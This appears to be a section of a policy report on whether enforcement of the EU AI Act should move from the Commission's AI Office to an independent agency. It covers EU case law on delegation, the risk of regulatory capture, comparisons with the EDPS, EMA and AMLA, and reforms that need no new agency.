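Judging by the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), setting up a new agency could take about seven years. The Commission proposed AMLA in July 2021, the law followed in mid-2024, and Bruegel expects the agency to be fully operational about four years after that. At that pace, an AI agency proposed in 2027 would be fully operational around 2034. Until then, the AI Office would have to investigate companies while its staff were unsure whether their jobs would move, perhaps to another country.

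An agency could also lose touch with lawmaking. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, think a decentralised agency could be more effective than the current office, but warn of isolation and "agency drift", in which an agency pursues aims that conflict with the Commission's. They suggest keeping some overlapping expertise inside the Commission to monitor the agency. Europe has so few specialists available that the EU would struggle to staff both the agency and the Commission.

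Studies show that EU agencies usually stay close to their "parent" department. Some find this somewhat reassuring, but it is a problem for supporters of independence. An AI agency that dealt mainly with DG CONNECT might be independent only on paper, and Ma found no benefit from that kind of independence.

#### Capture and lack of money

Ireland's Data Protection Commission shows that legal independence does not guarantee strict enforcement. It supervises most large American platforms under EU data protection law. Zenner and Koomen cite the campaign group noyb, which calculated that the regulator handled 99.93 percent of complaints without a substantive decision, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, which said the regulator had never completed an inquiry into Google. In 2025 Ireland appointed a former Meta lobbyist as a data protection commissioner. An AI agency would be just as exposed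 to a bad appointment, and it would depend on experts who could otherwise work for the companies it supervises.

Governments can also underfund an agency, but the Commission does not protect its own enforcers from this either. Its DMA teams had a 76 percent staffing shortfall in 2025, according to the same paper. The risk of capture is therefore a better argument for keeping enforcement in the Commission than the risk of underfunding.

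### What EU law allows an agency to decide

The legal limit on delegating enforcement to an independent body comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers levies to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the levies it owed. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if the courts can strictly review their use against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because that would shift responsibility to a body the treaties do not mention.

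The Court applied this less strictly in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), known as the short-selling case. EU legislation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) ban short selling (betting that prices will fall) in emergencies. The UK argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only if there was a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability and national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult another EU body and review its measures regularly. An agency can therefore make difficult judgements with serious consequences, as long as the legislation sets precise conditions.

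CERRE also relies on the Court's 2024 *Banco Popular* judgment, which repeated that the test is whether the powers are "precisely delineated". The case helps an AI agency less than the quotation suggests. The Court held that the plan for Banco Popular drawn up by the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, became binding only when the Commission endorsed it. If an AI agency's most important decisions needed the same endorsement, the Commission, a political body, would again control them.

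#### Applying the limit to AI models

The powers to request information and evaluate models would be the easiest to transfer, because they are technical and serve to establish facts. It should also be possible to transfer the power to impose fines for false answers or refusing access, though legislators would be wise to add a formula for calculating them. The rules for ESMA's fines on credit rating agencies, for example, set basic amounts for each type of breach and adjust them for aggravating and mitigating factors.

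Deciding whether a provider has reduced systemic risk enough is harder to delegate. Bruegel considers the AI Act less vulnerable to a *Meroni* challenge than the DMA because it is mainly product regulation, but concedes in a footnote that the duty to mitigate systemic risk may involve discretion. This duty is the law's central requirement for frontier models. The Act does not set an acceptable probability that a model helps someone make a pathogen, so an agency that set one would be making policy. It could more safely check whether a provider had met a standard set by the Commission or the legislators.

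The power to recall a model would be the most contested. Article 93 allows a recall where "necessary and appropriate", which is much vaguer than ESMA's conditions. Legislators could solve this by requiring specific evidence, a time limit and regular review. The power to change the compute threshold would have to stay with the Commission, because the treaties let legislators delegate such amendments only to it.

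### How three existing bodies compare

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and AMLA have each solved part of the problem.

| | AI Office | EDPS | EMA | AMLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it supervises | AI models and some AI systems | EU institutions' use of personal data and AI | Medicines | 40 financial groups directly |
| Who takes the main decisions | The Commission | The supervisor | The Commission, on EMA's scientific advice | AMLA's executive board |
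| Who chooses its head | The Commission | Parliament and Council, from a Commission shortlist | EMA's management board, on a Commission proposal | The Council, with Parliament's approval, from a Commission shortlist |
| Main funding | DG CONNECT and an EU digital programme | Its own section of the EU budget | Industry fees | Industry fees and the EU budget |
| Who can impose fines | The Commission | The supervisor, but only on EU bodies | The Commission, after EMA investigates | AMLA |

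The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is the closest to what supporters of an independent AI enforcer want, because it can fine companies without the Commission's approval. Its creation shows that legislators are willing to set up such a body, but it has yet to supervise any company directly, so it is too early to tell whether it works.

The EDPS is the most independent of the three, but its opponents are EU institutions, which cannot threaten it with tariffs. Its internal organisation is more relevant. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026), then the supervisor, told MEPs that the EDPS had set up a separate unit for its new duties under the AI Act to keep them organisationally independent of its data protection work. He also credited the Parliament with helping to secure staff for the unit during budget negotiations.

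The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is an example of a compromise that would fit well within the *Meroni* limit. Its scientists assess a medicine and publish their opinion, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise it. The Commission almost always follows the advice, partly because it would have to explain publicly any decision to depart from it. A similar AI agency could test a frontier model, publish its conclusions without the dangerous details, and recommend a measure. The Commission could still give in to a tariff threat, but the public would know what advice it had rejected.

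### Reforms that need no new agency

The Commission could get some of the effect of moving enforcement to an independent body by publishing its reasons whenever it closes a qualified alert from the scientific panel without acting. To do this, it would only have to amend its own implementing regulation. If publication would reveal a security flaw, it could give the panel its reasons immediately and publish them after the provider had fixed the flaw.

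A supervisory fee on model providers, which the AI Act does not charge, could give enforcement a protected budget. The DSA charges the largest platforms up to 0.05 percent of their worldwide net income, so a company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. That formula would suit AI badly because a developer that makes a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models. A flat fee for each systemic-risk provider would work better. At an assumed €120,000 a year each, including overheads, the 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends would cost €19.2 million a year. If 12 providers shared that equally, each would pay €1.6 million, a small sum for companies that train frontier models. Legislators would have to approve the fee and reserve the income for enforcement.

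The College could permanently delegate the steps that prepare a case to the director-general of DG CONNECT. By the time the College voted on a fine, the case would be finished and the company, and probably the press, would know about it, so it would be harder for the College to back down quietly. Delegation alone would not make the officials independent, because a commissioner could still instruct them. The Commission could amend its 2024 decision on the office to forbid such instructions, but a later College could remove the ban. Only legislation like that protecting OLAF would bind future Colleges.

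The Commission could separate enforcement from promotion by moving the AI Safety unit and the Regulation and Compliance unit into a directorate without responsibility for AI adoption, or even under a different commissioner. Officials often defend the present arrangement by citing the benefits of keeping everything in one organisation. Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI Office and the teams for the DSA and DMA have struggled to coordinate even on deepfakes, although all of them are part of the Commission. A separate directorate would lose some contact with industry, but its director would no longer have adoption targets to meet.

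Zenner and Koomen also propose legal deadlines for each stage of a case, from opening to final decision, based on the 12 to 15 months in the EU's new rules for cross-border data protection cases. A missed deadline would go to an oversight board and then, if necessary, to an appeal body. A simpler version for the AI Office would require the Commission to report every missed deadline to the Parliament. This would help with delayed cases but not with cases the Commission never opens.

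Publishing reasons and separating the units are the best places to start, because the Commission can do both without new legislation. Neither step would stop the College of Commissioners from rejecting a fine for political reasons.

### Sharing the work between the office, the Board and the panel

Novelli and colleagues generally favour dividing tasks between a Commission department and one or more arm's-length agencies that work with it. For the existing office, they call for clearer rules on its decision-making authority, financial independence and choice of outside experts. They also want a narrow reading of the exceptions that let the Commission withhold documents to protect commercial interests. The office only prepares the Commission's decisions, so without such a reading outsiders may never learn what it advised.

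They would also merge the scientific panel with the Advisory Forum, or at least have them publish a joint annual report, because both give expert advice. For supervising models, a full merger would be a mistake. Industry has seats on the Forum, so a merged body, unlike a joint report, could give companies votes on whether to issue an alert about their own models.

The other main proposal is a coordination hub for all the EU bodies that deal with AI, such as the data protection board and the medicines agency. It could prevent contradictory decisions about the same product, but it would do little to reduce political pressure, since the Commission would keep its powers.

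The existing bodies have begun to coordinate on their own. According to Uuk, the AI Board adopted new rules of procedure in November 2026 that provide for a chair elected for two years. Ireland chaired that month's meeting because it held the Council's rotating six-month presidency. A longer term should help the Board follow slow investigations, but its role remains advisory.

### What the Parliament and the member states have backed

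In October 2020 the Parliament asked the Commission to consider giving enforcement of the future DSA to an existing or new EU authority. The Commission kept the most important powers itself. The Greens in the Parliament still support a digital enforcement agency, according to CERRE.

The Parliament as a whole has called for stricter enforcement more often than for a different enforcer. An April 2026 draft resolution on the DMA, quoted by Agence Europe, objected to foreign pressure on the EU to weaken its rules. In a reply to another resolution, the European Commission (2026) defended its record under the DSA by citing its €120 million fine on X. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026) reports that MEPs voted 405 to 133 on 12 November 2026 for a resolution proposing a parliamentary "AI observatory". The observatory would help committees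 evaluate AI laws but would not enforce them.

Ministers from 13 member states discussed a single EU digital regulator in October 2025, though this does not mean they endorsed it. Zenner and Koomen describe resistance from Ireland, which hosts most of the American platforms, and from Germany, which wants to protect its federal and state powers. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* that national governments are also reluctant to pay for a new body. The Parliament and the Council had their most recent chance to change who enforces the AI Act in the 2026 Omnibus, but they gave the AI Office more work and left it inside the Commission.

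Both institutions left the question open in the Act. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the office's powers and resources by August 2028, and to assess by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency to fix shortcomings in enforcement. The Commission will therefore judge whether to give up its own powers. If it proposed an agency in August 2029 and legislators moved as fast as they did with AMLA, the agency would be fully operational in 2036.
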